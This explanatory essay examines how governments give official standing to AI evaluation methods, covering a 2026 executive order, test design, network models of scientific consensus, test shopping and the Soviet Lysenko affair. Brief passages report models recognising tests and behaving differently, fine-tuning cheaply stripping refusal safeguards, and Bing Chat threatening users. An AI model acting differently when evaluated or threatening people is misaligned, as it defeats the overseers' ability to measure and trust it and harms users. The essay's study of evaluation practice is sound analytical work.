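# When governments decide which AI evaluation methods and safety claims count

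## What it means for a government to settle a technical question

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which AI models count as especially capable in cyber operations. The government asks the developer of such a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days' access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners.

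The NSA director's finding is an official determination, meaning an act that gives a method, result or claim legal or administrative standing. Public bodies routinely make such determinations about other things, such as medicines and car seats. AI is harder because the people who build the tests still disagree about what the tests measure, and the systems change within months. An agency that names an official test may stop developers from choosing whichever test they pass, but it may also entrench a test that misses the danger.

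### Evaluations and the claims that rest on them

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A common test of cyber capability is the "capture the flag" task, in which the evaluator hides a piece of data, the flag, in a target computer system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, wrote before February 2025, lists such tasks among the institute's main tools, partly because software can score them by checking whether the model returned the flag. A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator also supplies a harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions around the model during the test, and the score depends on both the model and the harness.

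Behaviour tests examine what a model does when it has a choice. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024), a working paper on general-purpose AI (GPAI) from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes how a model could behave from how it would behave. Its example of a behaviour test is one in which Meta's testers sent the company's Llama 3 model requests for harmful content and measured its tendency to comply.

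Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and evaluators try to get past the refusals with unusual prompts or with fine-tuning, a short course of further training on chosen examples. Paskov and colleagues point out that fine-tuning removes these safeguards cheaply and that Meta's test of Llama 3 did not account for this. They conclude that Meta's result is a poor guide to the model's real-world risk.

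Capability and behaviour can differ in less obvious ways. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale AI wrote it with the US Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and ran about 30 models on it. The best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, which is a measure of capability. The test also revealed how the models behaved, because they answered most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use. A regulator who looked only at the flags would have overestimated the models' caution.

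A safety claim states that a system is, or is not, dangerous in a named respect, and a test score alone does not amount to one. An example is the claim that a model gives an inexperienced criminal no serious help with a cyberattack. On the AI Security Institute's account, evaluators start with a risk model, which describes how the harm could happen, including who the attacker is, what he lacks and what the AI system would supply. From this they identify the capability that would remove the attacker's obstacle. They usually cannot test that capability directly, because they cannot, for example, attack a real power station, so they devise proxy tasks and must show that these resemble the real thing. The institute aimed to fix in advance the threshold, which is the score at which a rule applies to the system. Evaluators then run the tests and compare the results with what people achieve using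 existing tools such as a search engine. If the model crosses the threshold, a claim that it is safe must rest on its safeguards, which the evaluators also try to defeat.

Each of these steps can fail. The prompts may come from experts when the risk model concerns a novice. The tasks may also cover too narrow a range. The institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area was weak evidence about the others. Most disputes about AI evaluations concern what specialists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

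A model's success on a test is also stronger evidence than its failure. A model that captures the flag has the capability, but one that fails may lack it, may have had a weak harness or an evaluator with too little time, or may have recognised the test and behaved differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the most that a determined attacker might get out of a model. It judged the science "too nascent" for certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. The methods have developed since that early assessment, but failure on a test still does not prove that a model lacks the capability.

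### Acting on a test and ruling on the truth

Suppose a developer will release a model on Tuesday and a regulator must choose a test by Monday. None of the available tests satisfies the specialists. The regulator picks one anyway, and may well be right to, because otherwise the model would be released unexamined.

The regulator needs a rough idea of the odds and the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss if a dangerous model is released unchecked, and *C* the loss from holding back any model for a month. If the delay would prevent *L*, holding the model back is better whenever *pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*. If *L* is 50 units and *C* is 2, the regulator should hold back every model that has more than a 4% chance of being dangerous. She can therefore sensibly hold back a model with a 10% chance without asserting whether it is dangerous, even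 though it is nine times as likely to be harmless.

When an agency rules on what is true, by contrast, it declares that the model is dangerous, or that the chosen test is the correct measure of danger, and treats the question as closed. If a rival test then brings *p* down to 3%, the delay should end under the decision rule, since 3% is below the 4% line, but nothing happens under the ruling because nobody is tracking *p* any longer. Withdrawing a ruling also requires the agency to admit that it was wrong, while revising a decision does not.

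Some questions should be closed. Health agencies, for example, don't need to reconsider every year whether lead is poisonous. The problem arises when an agency makes a choice under time pressure and people later treat it as a settled fact.

A government can settle a technical question without anyone intending it. The agency had reasons and doubts when it chose the test, but other people use the label it issues. A model that falls below a cyber threshold becomes "not covered", and a hurried reader takes this to mean "not dangerous", even though the test didn't cover, say, biological weapons. Lawmakers and procurement officers then write the label into their own rules, and developers tune their products to the test. Changing the test now costs money and makes results harder to compare with earlier years. Researchers who preferred another method find that their results affect nothing, so they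 do less of that work. The evidence that might have reopened the question never appears, and after some years people take its absence as confirmation that the test was right.

How quickly errors get corrected depends on who can notice them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to Executive Order 14409 because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside body with the relevant expertise checks either step. Paskov and colleagues favour standards for AI evaluation but think rigid ones could do harm in such a young field, so they propose a standing group of independent researchers to keep revising them. But developers cannot plan around a test that changes every few months, and its scores are hard to compare from one year to the next.

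### Five degrees of official standing

"Official" covers a wide range. A method can have any of five degrees of standing, each more restrictive than the one before.

- Recognised: a public body endorses a method or helps to make it, and nobody has to use it. DualChem has this standing through CAISSI's part in it.
- Presumed sufficient: a developer who follows the method counts as having met a legal duty unless someone shows otherwise, and may also meet the duty by another route. Harmonised standards under the European Union's AI Act work this way for high-risk systems.
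- Required: developers must use the method and are free to add others. The AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, although the EU had not yet fixed the procedures when Paskov and colleagues wrote in 2024.
- The only one accepted: rival methods remain legal but have no effect on the official result. Only the NSA director's finding makes a model a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409, whatever the developer's own tests show.
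- Rivals forbidden: the state punishes or suppresses work with other methods, as Soviet authorities did with Mendelian genetics after 1948.

The lower degrees allow test shopping, in which a developer picks whichever accepted test or auditor is most likely to pass its product. From the fourth degree up, the developer has no such choice, but the system then depends entirely on the official test being a good one, and fewer people have a reason to check whether it is.

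The degree to which a government has settled a question may differ between paper and practice. The White House wrote into the June order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nonetheless calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A recognised test can likewise become unavoidable once large customers refuse to buy without it.

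### Other levers

A government can favour one side of a technical dispute without ranking methods, by deciding who may test. The EU's AI Act names at least three parties who may evaluate a general-purpose model: its provider, the AI Office, and independent experts acting for that office. For the United States, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate certain federally funded research centres as assessors, on the grounds that they take no money from the developers they would judge. Licensing assessors in this way keeps out those who are incompetent or have conflicts of interest, but it also gives the licensing body a say over which schools of thought are recognised.

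Access to the models matters as much, and so does how long it lasts. In the AI Security Institute's early scheme, a light automated round took one to two weeks including the report, a standard round took another one to two weeks, and the most thorough round took several weeks more. Worrying results in one round triggered the next. All three rounds together would probably take longer than the 30 days in the American order. Governments can also cut off access. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, records that the administration required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

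A government that controls what is published about an evaluation also controls who can find and correct its mistakes. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. Hickok, who criticizes the June order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), grants that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that there is also reason to withhold test questions because models learn tests that circulate widely, which makes their scores less meaningful. But Hickok also notes that academics and smaller companies will have no way to learn what the threshold is or how consistently the agency applies it.

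Governments can also influence technical questions through funding, though more slowly. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, which ABC News reports is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and this limits how many methods it can try. Funding can also influence rule-makers. Under the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states whose AI laws the administration judges "onerous" lose eligibility for part of a federal broadband fund.

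Last, a government can prescribe vocabulary. Trump's order of 29 September 2026, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their reports, websites and policy documents. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page introducing the US standards institute's AI testing work, carried the new term by the following day. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* notes that researchers already used the word for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. The order applies it to everything that the existing legal definition of AI covers. Federal evaluators now need a different term to report that a system falls well short of superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

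### What the evidence has to decide

The open question is how different degrees of official standing help or harm the detection of danger, and under what conditions. Those conditions include how mature the method is, whether outsiders can check it, and how easily the agency can change its mind. Hardly anyone defends the extremes, in which governments name no tests or ban every alternative to the tests they name.

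Six kinds of evidence bear on this. Researchers can use formal models to work out exactly when, for example, a single mandatory test beats a free choice among several, but not how often the models' assumptions hold. Histories such as that of Soviet genetics trace the effects of closing a question over decades, including the damage and how it was repaired. But historians rarely study rulings that did no harm, so the sample is skewed, and the effects of a ruling are hard to separate from those of dictatorship. Statistical studies of restricted research are better at isolating causes because they can compare a restricted field with a similar unrestricted one. However, they usually count papers or patents, which don't show how many dangers went unnoticed.

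Official tests in other fields can often be checked against what later happened on the road or in the hospital. It is uncertain how far the lessons from those tests apply to AI, because an AI system, unlike a car, can gain new abilities after its test when someone writes better software around it. Experiments on AI evaluation test AI systems directly, and can establish whether two methods agree or whether a small change to the test harness moves a score across a threshold, but they leave out the conduct of government agencies, which is half of the problem.

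The only evidence about governments and AI together comes from observing the regimes now in force. That record is short, and some of it is unavailable. In mid-October 2026, more than four months after the June order, the administration had still not published its framework, and one of the open questions Conner listed was which models it covers.

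## Arguments and formal models for and against closing a dispute by authority

The best-known statement of the philosophical case against letting an authority close a dispute is the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that they cannot be wrong. The silenced opinion may be true, or it may be false and still contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is wholly true, people come to hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it when nobody may contest it. If nobody were allowed to question Newton's physics, for example, he thought people could not be as sure of it as they were.

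Mill also considered the objection that governments have to act on beliefs they cannot prove. He agreed that they must, but he saw a great difference between relying on an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it and protecting the opinion from such attempts. By this standard, a government may require developers to pass a particular test as long as researchers remain free to show that the test is a bad one, but it may not forbid rival methods.

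In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made a related argument by comparing research to a group of people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They do best if each watches the others and takes whatever step has just become possible. If they all waited for instructions from one director, the group could achieve no more than the director could work out alone. Polanyi accepted that journals reject work that specialists find implausible, but he wanted this authority spread among many scientists, each judging the fields next to his own. His argument counts strongly against an arrangement like that of Executive Order 14409, in which one office holds the standard and outsiders cannot see it. It is weaker where the people doing the research earn more from one result than from another, as AI developers do.

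In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that ambition can lead researchers to work on less promising methods. This helps the community, since the favourite may fail, but researchers who only want to be right will all join the favourite. Suppose ten laboratories work on a method with a 60% chance of success, and the first to succeed gets the credit. Each has a 6% chance of getting it. A laboratory that switches to a neglected method with a 15% chance of success more than doubles its chance of credit, and raises the chance that at least one method works from 60% to 66%. A regulator who accepts only one test takes away the credit for working on any other.

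### How honest researchers can agree too soon

Kitcher worried about motives, but a community can abandon the better option even when all its members are honest and reason correctly. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They know the old treatment well, and studying it further gives them no information about the new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so two stay with the old treatment and two try the new one.

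The new treatment is in fact better, but both trials happen to go slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Under Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, and the two together multiply them by four-ninths. The most optimistic researcher started with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, about 1.94, and ends with odds of 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. All four researchers now put the probability below one half, so they return to the old treatment and no further evidence about the new one will appear. The chance of two such results when the new treatment is better is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would have ended at about 0.56 and run another trial.

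Zollman's full model, which he took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this many times. The old option succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, and the researchers don't know which. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new option is better. In every round she tries whichever option she favours *n* times, sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, and updates her belief. If someone succeeds *k* times in *n* tries of the new option, the odds that it is better are multiplied by

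((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2*k* − *n*)

so that more than half successes raise the odds and fewer than half lower them. A run ends when everybody has gone back to the old option, or when everybody is more than 99.99% sure of the new one.

Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees everyone's results with rings in which each researcher sees only two neighbours' results. In 10,000 runs for each group size, the rings found the better option more often, but the fully connected groups were much faster. An unlucky batch of data in a ring misleads only a few people, and the others go on collecting evidence that can later correct the mistake.

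The failure in this model occurs because only people who use the new option learn anything about it, so once everyone has dropped it, nothing can bring it back. A ban on a rival test immediately puts a field in that position, regardless of the evidence for that test. The comparison is limited, though, because Zollman's community has no authority, and he varied how much the researchers hear from each other.

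Zollman's result is also narrower than it first appeared. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings. Zollman had given the better option a success rate of 50.1%. With ten researchers making 1,000 tries each per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when that rate was 51%, and it vanished from 52.5% upwards. The advantage shrinks because honest data mislead less often as the success rate rises. About 46% of batches of 1,000 tries contain fewer than 500 successes, and so point the wrong way, when the rate is 50.1%, compared with only about 5% when it is 52.5%.

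The advantage of less communication also shrinks in large communities. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, rings found the better option in every run and fully connected groups found it in 99.12%, but rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected groups. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only where learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data per round and nearly equal options. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that the value of diversity depends on how difficult the problem is. He adds that in several laboratory experiments, groups of people searching for good solutions sometimes did better when members saw less of each other's work.

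Some AI evaluations are hard in this sense. Software can score a capture-the-flag task thousands of times, so unlucky runs soon average out. A trial of whether a model helps novices do a dangerous task better needs human volunteers, so it is small and expensive, and few groups can run one. An early ruling on whether models help novices is therefore more likely to rest on bad luck. More data corrects only for bad luck, however. Zollman's researchers always read their results correctly, but AI evaluators may be measuring the wrong property. Repeating a test with poor construct validity makes everyone more confident in the wrong answer.

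A field can avoid premature consensus without keeping researchers ignorant. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer stubborn researchers, or ones who keep trying both options, and suggest requiring a minimum amount of data before a field accepts or drops a theory. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) likewise treat reduced contact as only one of five ways to avoid settling too early. But stubbornness can also prevent agreement. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) found that either extreme starting beliefs or limited information can maintain a useful division of labour, but that researchers with both never agree.

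A government could apply some of these remedies itself. It could refuse to drop a rival test before a set number of trials, or reserve part of its testing budget for methods it does not currently favour. Zollman's 2025 review gives a reason for public money here: individuals left to themselves will probably explore doubtful options too little, because they bear the burden while everyone else benefits. The models therefore support setting conditions on when an authority may close a dispute, but not a ban on doing so.

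### Verdicts without the evidence behind them

What the authority publishes also matters. Economists study information cascades, which Zollman's review illustrates with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but she has already heard three people say red. The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to cancel her own draw, so she says red as well. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so the group never learns what they drew. It can settle on the wrong colour even when its draws, taken together, favour the right one. Experiments with paid volunteers have largely confirmed this for groups, although individuals sometimes break the cascade by trusting their own draw.

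Governments that rely on each other's findings face the same problem if they share only their verdicts. Suppose one agency judges a model harmless based on thin evidence, and a second defers to it despite mildly worrying results of its own. A third agency then sees two clearances and mistakes them for independent checks. If the agencies had shared their data, the third could have seen that most of it suggested the model might be harmful.

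Even shared data may not be enough if everybody obtained it with the same method. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that the failures of an accepted theory often become visible only when it is compared with a rival. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) built a simulation around this idea in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, using the eighteenth-century dispute over combustion. The older theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston and should lose weight, while the newer one held that they take in oxygen and that some should gain weight. Eight simulated researchers observed gas uptake and eight observed changes in weight.

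When the two groups exchanged only what each theory predicted, the gas observers kept favouring phlogiston. When they also exchanged how strongly the evidence had led them to favour each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Hallgren and colleagues gave other simulated researchers a single model instead of two rival theories. These researchers adjusted their estimates as evidence came in, but their beliefs could not represent a change in the explanation itself. An agency that collects scores from one official test is in a similar position. The scores can become very precise without showing whether another test would catch more of the dangerous models. The simulation only illustrates this point, since its designers supplied both theories at the start and one of them fitted the evidence better.

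### Doubt as a delaying tactic

The arguments so far depend on everyone being honest and on delay doing little harm. Either condition may fail when an industry faces regulation. Wu and O'Connor (2021) point out that the mechanisms that keep scientists' approaches diverse can also do harm by preventing a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. If the theory is that a product kills people, slow agreement leads to more deaths.

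Some industries have deliberately delayed agreement. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how interested parties kept disputes open over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They could seldom prove that their products were safe, but they could delay action by promoting whatever research cast doubt on the danger and calling for more study. This uses Mill's principle in a way he did not intend. Because any theory can be questioned, a regulator who waits until nobody questions it may never act.

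Rosenstock and colleagues report that Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2015) added biased agents to the network models. These agents try to win the community over to their own view whatever the evidence. In that model well-connected communities did better than sparse ones, the reverse of Zollman's finding. Isolation can protect researchers from misleading chance results, but it seems to leave them more exposed to biased agents. A regulator therefore needs to know which is the greater threat before deciding how freely evidence should circulate.

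In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner extended a model of scientists to include policy makers, who learn from the scientists, and a propagandist, who shows the policy makers a biased sample of the evidence. Suppose a new treatment works 60% of the time and the old one 50%, and scientists test the new one on 10,000 patients. If they run 1,000 studies of ten patients each, about 166 studies will show a success rate below half by chance. The propagandist can send all 166 to the policy makers without inventing anything. If the scientists instead run 100 studies of 100 patients each, the propagandist can expect to find fewer than two such studies. A developer can do the same with AI tests by running many short evaluations and reporting only those that came out well. A rule that sets a minimum test size and requires developers to report every run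 removes most of this opportunity, but only a body with some authority can enforce it.

### The quarrel over evidence-based AI policy

Both sides of this argument have reappeared in disputes over AI law. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced models, he said regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote to him that there was little scientific evidence of models causing mass casualties. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 other researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

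Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is indispensable but object to waiting for it. They argue that the existing evidence is biased by who produces it and by what is easy to measure. Companies choose which failures to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Harms without precedent also leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch on which it exploded. A legislature that acts only on existing evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks.

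Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks and report incidents. They grant that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. If a registration rule covers a company unnecessarily, that company does some extra paperwork, which they consider negligible compared with the risks.

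They list 15 such measures, including protection for whistleblowers and a power for courts to compare one developer's safety documents with those of its peers. They also stress that documents need outside scrutiny, and they found that in February 2025 none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required an independent third party to assess a developer's risks. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because a court may later see the memo, and without a legal duty to keep records a developer has a reason to stay ignorant.

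Industry objects that such rules are a burden and a first step towards stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply to the first objection that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They reply to the second that if the information led to stricter rules, it would do so by persuading lawmakers, which is what evidence-based policy is for. The first reply is weaker because a practice that is cheap for a very large company may be expensive for a small one, and a threshold based on computing power or cost only partly separates the two.

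The two camps agree more than their dispute suggests. Casper and colleagues note that Bommasani's group also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reports, though without saying what regulators should do about them. They also criticise five of the group's 17 authors for not disclosing ties to companies that AI rules might affect. This criticism is a reason to read the group's article carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument for a high standard of evidence before heavy commitments.

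The comparison between AI and tobacco is imperfect because, as Hiscott (2025) observes in *Smokescreen*, a popular version of the same case, some leaders of AI companies publicise the dangers of their products, which tobacco executives did not do. Her cynical explanation is that a company that stresses how difficult the danger is to deal with may persuade regulators to rely on its expertise. If she is right, a developer can benefit from closing the dispute as well as from delaying it. When a strict standard seems likely, the developer may prefer delay until the official test is one that its models pass.

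Even process rules involve some choice of methods, because someone must decide what counts as a risk assessment. Otherwise, developers will write empty ones. Casper and colleagues propose independent assessments whose reports must state their methods and findings. This helps outsiders judge them, but the proposal leaves open who picks the assessor, which can matter more than how many methods the law allows.

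### Two tests and who chooses between them

Suppose a regulator uses an official test, A, which catches 60% of dangerous models. Researchers propose a rival, B, which the regulator thinks is equally likely to catch 40% or 90%. If she bans B, detection stays at 60%. If she immediately replaces A with B, detection averages 65% across the two possibilities, but there is an even chance that it falls to 40%.

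She can do better by trying B on ten models already known to be dangerous and adopting it if it catches at least seven. A strong B passes this trial 98.7% of the time and a weak one 5.5% of the time. If B is strong, average detection is 0.987 × 90% + 0.013 × 60%, or 89.6%. If B is weak, average detection is 0.055 × 40% + 0.945 × 60%, or 58.9%. The average of the two is 74%, and perfect knowledge of B would give 75%, so a larger trial could add only about one percentage point.

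Seven is also the right threshold. If B catches exactly seven, there is a 57% chance that it is the strong version, and she can expect it to catch 69% of dangerous models, more than A would. If it catches six, that chance falls to 9%, and she should keep A.

A ban can still be right. With the same line at seven, the trial is better than the ban whenever the chance that B is strong exceeds about 3.6%. Below that, the risk of adopting a weak test by accident outweighs the possible benefit of finding a strong one, so a regulator may reasonably refuse to try a test that is very unlikely to work. The calculation also assumes that trials cost little and that the ten known models resemble the dangerous ones she will meet later, which is a large assumption for AI.

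So far, the regulator has decided which test counts. If she instead accepts either test, a developer can run both in private and submit whichever one its model passes. A dangerous model is then caught only if both tests would catch it. If B is the weak version and the tests make their errors independently, the regulator catches 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, of dangerous models. If models must pass both tests, a dangerous model escapes only when both miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, of the time, so the regulator catches 76%.

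The stricter rule, which stops a model if either test flags it, also stops more safe models. If each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models and their errors are independent, the stricter rule stops 19% of safe models, while a rule that requires both tests to flag a model stops 1%.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught if B is weak | Dangerous models caught if B is strong | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
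| Only A counts | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Developer picks the test | 24% | 54% | 1% |
| Model must pass both | 76% | 96% | 19% |

When developers can choose their test, adding even a strong rival makes detection worse. B alone would catch 90% of dangerous models, but offering it alongside the existing test lowers the detection rate from 60% to 54%, because a dangerous model then needs to pass only one of the two. With three independent tests that each catch 60%, the detection rate is only 22%. Test shopping can lower detection in this way even if no test is bad and no tester is corrupt.

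These results also depend on the assumption that the tests are independent. If the weaker test B catches only models that A also catches, free choice catches 40% and requiring both catches 60%. If B catches exactly the 40% that A misses, free choice catches nothing and requiring both catches everything. Requiring both tests therefore catches the most, and free choice the least, when the tests find different dangers.

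Allowing rival tests is thus a different policy from letting the tested party choose among them. Mill's and Zollman's arguments support only the first, because the regulator cannot learn that B is better unless someone is allowed to develop and try it. A government can leave every method legal, pay for trials of the promising ones and still decide which results count. It can also make test shopping less effective without ranking the tests. If a developer must name its test before running it, and knows that B is laxer, it can lower detection to 40% but not to 24%. If it must report every result, the regulator can combine the results as she likes.

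Developers can also shop for better results by changing the model they submit. Hiscott cites reports that Meta may have entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public benchmark and released a different one. A rule about which test to use doesn't prevent this unless the regulator also checks that the tested model is the released one.

Whether to require both tests depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous and the regulator uses the weak B. Requiring both tests catches 38 of the 50, compared with 30 for A alone, but holds back about 86 more safe models. With the losses assumed in the previous section, 50 units for a dangerous release and 2 for a month's delay, the extra catches prevent 400 units of loss and the extra delays add about 187, so the second test is worth requiring. If fewer than about 2.3% of models were dangerous, the second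 test would add more loss than it prevented, and the regulator would do better to rely on A alone while she looked for a stronger rival.

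## Soviet rulings on genetics, mental tests and statistics

In November 1929 four Soviet plant specialists wrote in an agricultural newspaper that a new crop treatment looked promising and needed thorough testing before farms adopted it. Officials ignored them and in 1931 ordered farms to start using the treatment at once, rejecting the kind of trial that the arithmetic above supports. Over the next two decades the affair became the best-known case of a government declaring a scientific question settled. The Communist Party also banned mental testing in schools in 1936, and an official conference defined the word "statistics" in 1954.

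### From a crop treatment to a doctrine

Vernalisation means chilling the seeds of winter wheat so that farmers can sow them in spring, which sometimes lets a crop ripen in a cold climate. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, promised that it would also raise yields greatly. According to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), researchers in Russia, Germany and the United States had already studied the technique and seen no such gain. Lysenko also believed that chilling a plant changed what its offspring inherited. Geneticists, following Gregor Mendel's nineteenth-century work, held that parents pass on discrete units, called genes, which chilling the plant would not change.

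Officials preferred Lysenko largely because he promised faster results. Stalin's forced collectivisation of farms had brought hunger, and Lysenko offered new crop varieties in two or three years, while geneticists offered them in four or five. *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), by the historian David Joravsky, puts more weight on this pressure for results than on Marxist theory. Lysenko collected much of his evidence through questionnaires to collective farms. A farm chairman whose superiors had ordered him to vernalise his seed had a strong reason to report success.

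By 1935 it was clear that vernalisation took too much labour and could stop seeds from germinating. Lysenko blamed enemies for these problems, which suited Stalin as the terror began. Lysenko's main opponent was Nikolai Vavilov, a plant geneticist who had gathered seeds in some 50 countries. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* reports that Vavilov's organisation had 400 research stations and about 20,000 workers in 1925. Vavilov lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1935, and Lysenko took it in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members. Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent complained to the prime minister that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet, and the police arrested Vavilov in 1940. He died of starvation in prison in early 1943.

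Genetics nevertheless remained legal. Schools and universities taught it, laboratories worked on it, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko in print until 1948. The state had required farms to use one of his methods but had not yet banned research that contradicted it.

### The session of August 1948

In October 1947 Lysenko asked Stalin for administrative measures against the geneticists. Stalin answered within days that the approach Lysenko claimed to represent, named after the fruit breeder Ivan Michurin, was the only scientific one. Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the science section of the Party's Central Committee, apparently did not know that Stalin had made up his mind. The following April he attacked Lysenko before party officials for suppressing other approaches. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign, and Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance, according to Seventeen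 Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*.

Historians disagree about how certain Lysenko's victory was. Nikolai Krementsov, in *Stalinist Science* (1997), stresses the Cold War, which turned the geneticists' foreign contacts from an asset into a liability. Borinskaya and colleagues agree that this mattered but think Lysenko was bound to win, partly because a second famine, after the war, left Stalin needing both a remedy and someone to blame. Lysenko was by then promising 15,000 kilograms per hectare from a branching wheat, about 20 times the usual yield.

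The Lenin Academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948, with about 700 people present. Stalin had edited Lysenko's opening address. Kirill Rossianov's *Editing Nature* (1993), a study of the drafts, found that Stalin removed much of the talk of "bourgeois" biology. Where Lysenko had written that every science has a class character, Stalin wrote a mocking laugh in the margin and asked about mathematics and Darwinism. He evidently wanted Lysenko's doctrine to pass as objective science.

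Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics or free discussion. In his closing statement, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Seven of the eight then recanted, three immediately and four later, though nobody had shown them a new experiment or a better argument. Joseph Rapoport, who worked on chemically induced mutations, refused, and the Party expelled him.

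Administrators carried out the ruling within weeks. On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had "actively fought against Michurinists". Three days later the Academy of Sciences of the USSR, the country's leading scientific body, confessed in *On the Question of the Status and Problems of Biological Science* (1948) that it had directed its biological institutes badly, and it obliged its naturalists to reorganise their work radically. Ministries closed departments and laboratories. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, including some on Darwinism, and destroyed mutant strains bred for research. A lost strain, unlike a textbook, may take years to replace, so destroying it makes the scientific question harder to reopen even after the politics change.

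The ruling also distorted the evidence in favour of the official method. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had bred a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods, but at the session he credited Michurinist biology. Anyone who later judged the official method by its harvests would have counted his wheat among its successes. The same could happen wherever a regulator accepts only one method. Specialists may privately rely on another and report their results under the approved name, making the approved method look better than it is.

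### Dismissals, famine and the way back

Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed the Academy of Sciences' commission on the history of Soviet genetics, reported that 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, lost their jobs in autumn 1948 alone. He put the total number of people dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership at "several thousands". Borinskaya and colleagues quote both figures. Popular accounts often state that the regime dismissed 3,000 biologists. That number is about right for everyone whose career suffered, but some of those people were demoted rather than dismissed. Strunnikov's total is an estimate, and it leaves out the earlier arrests and killings.

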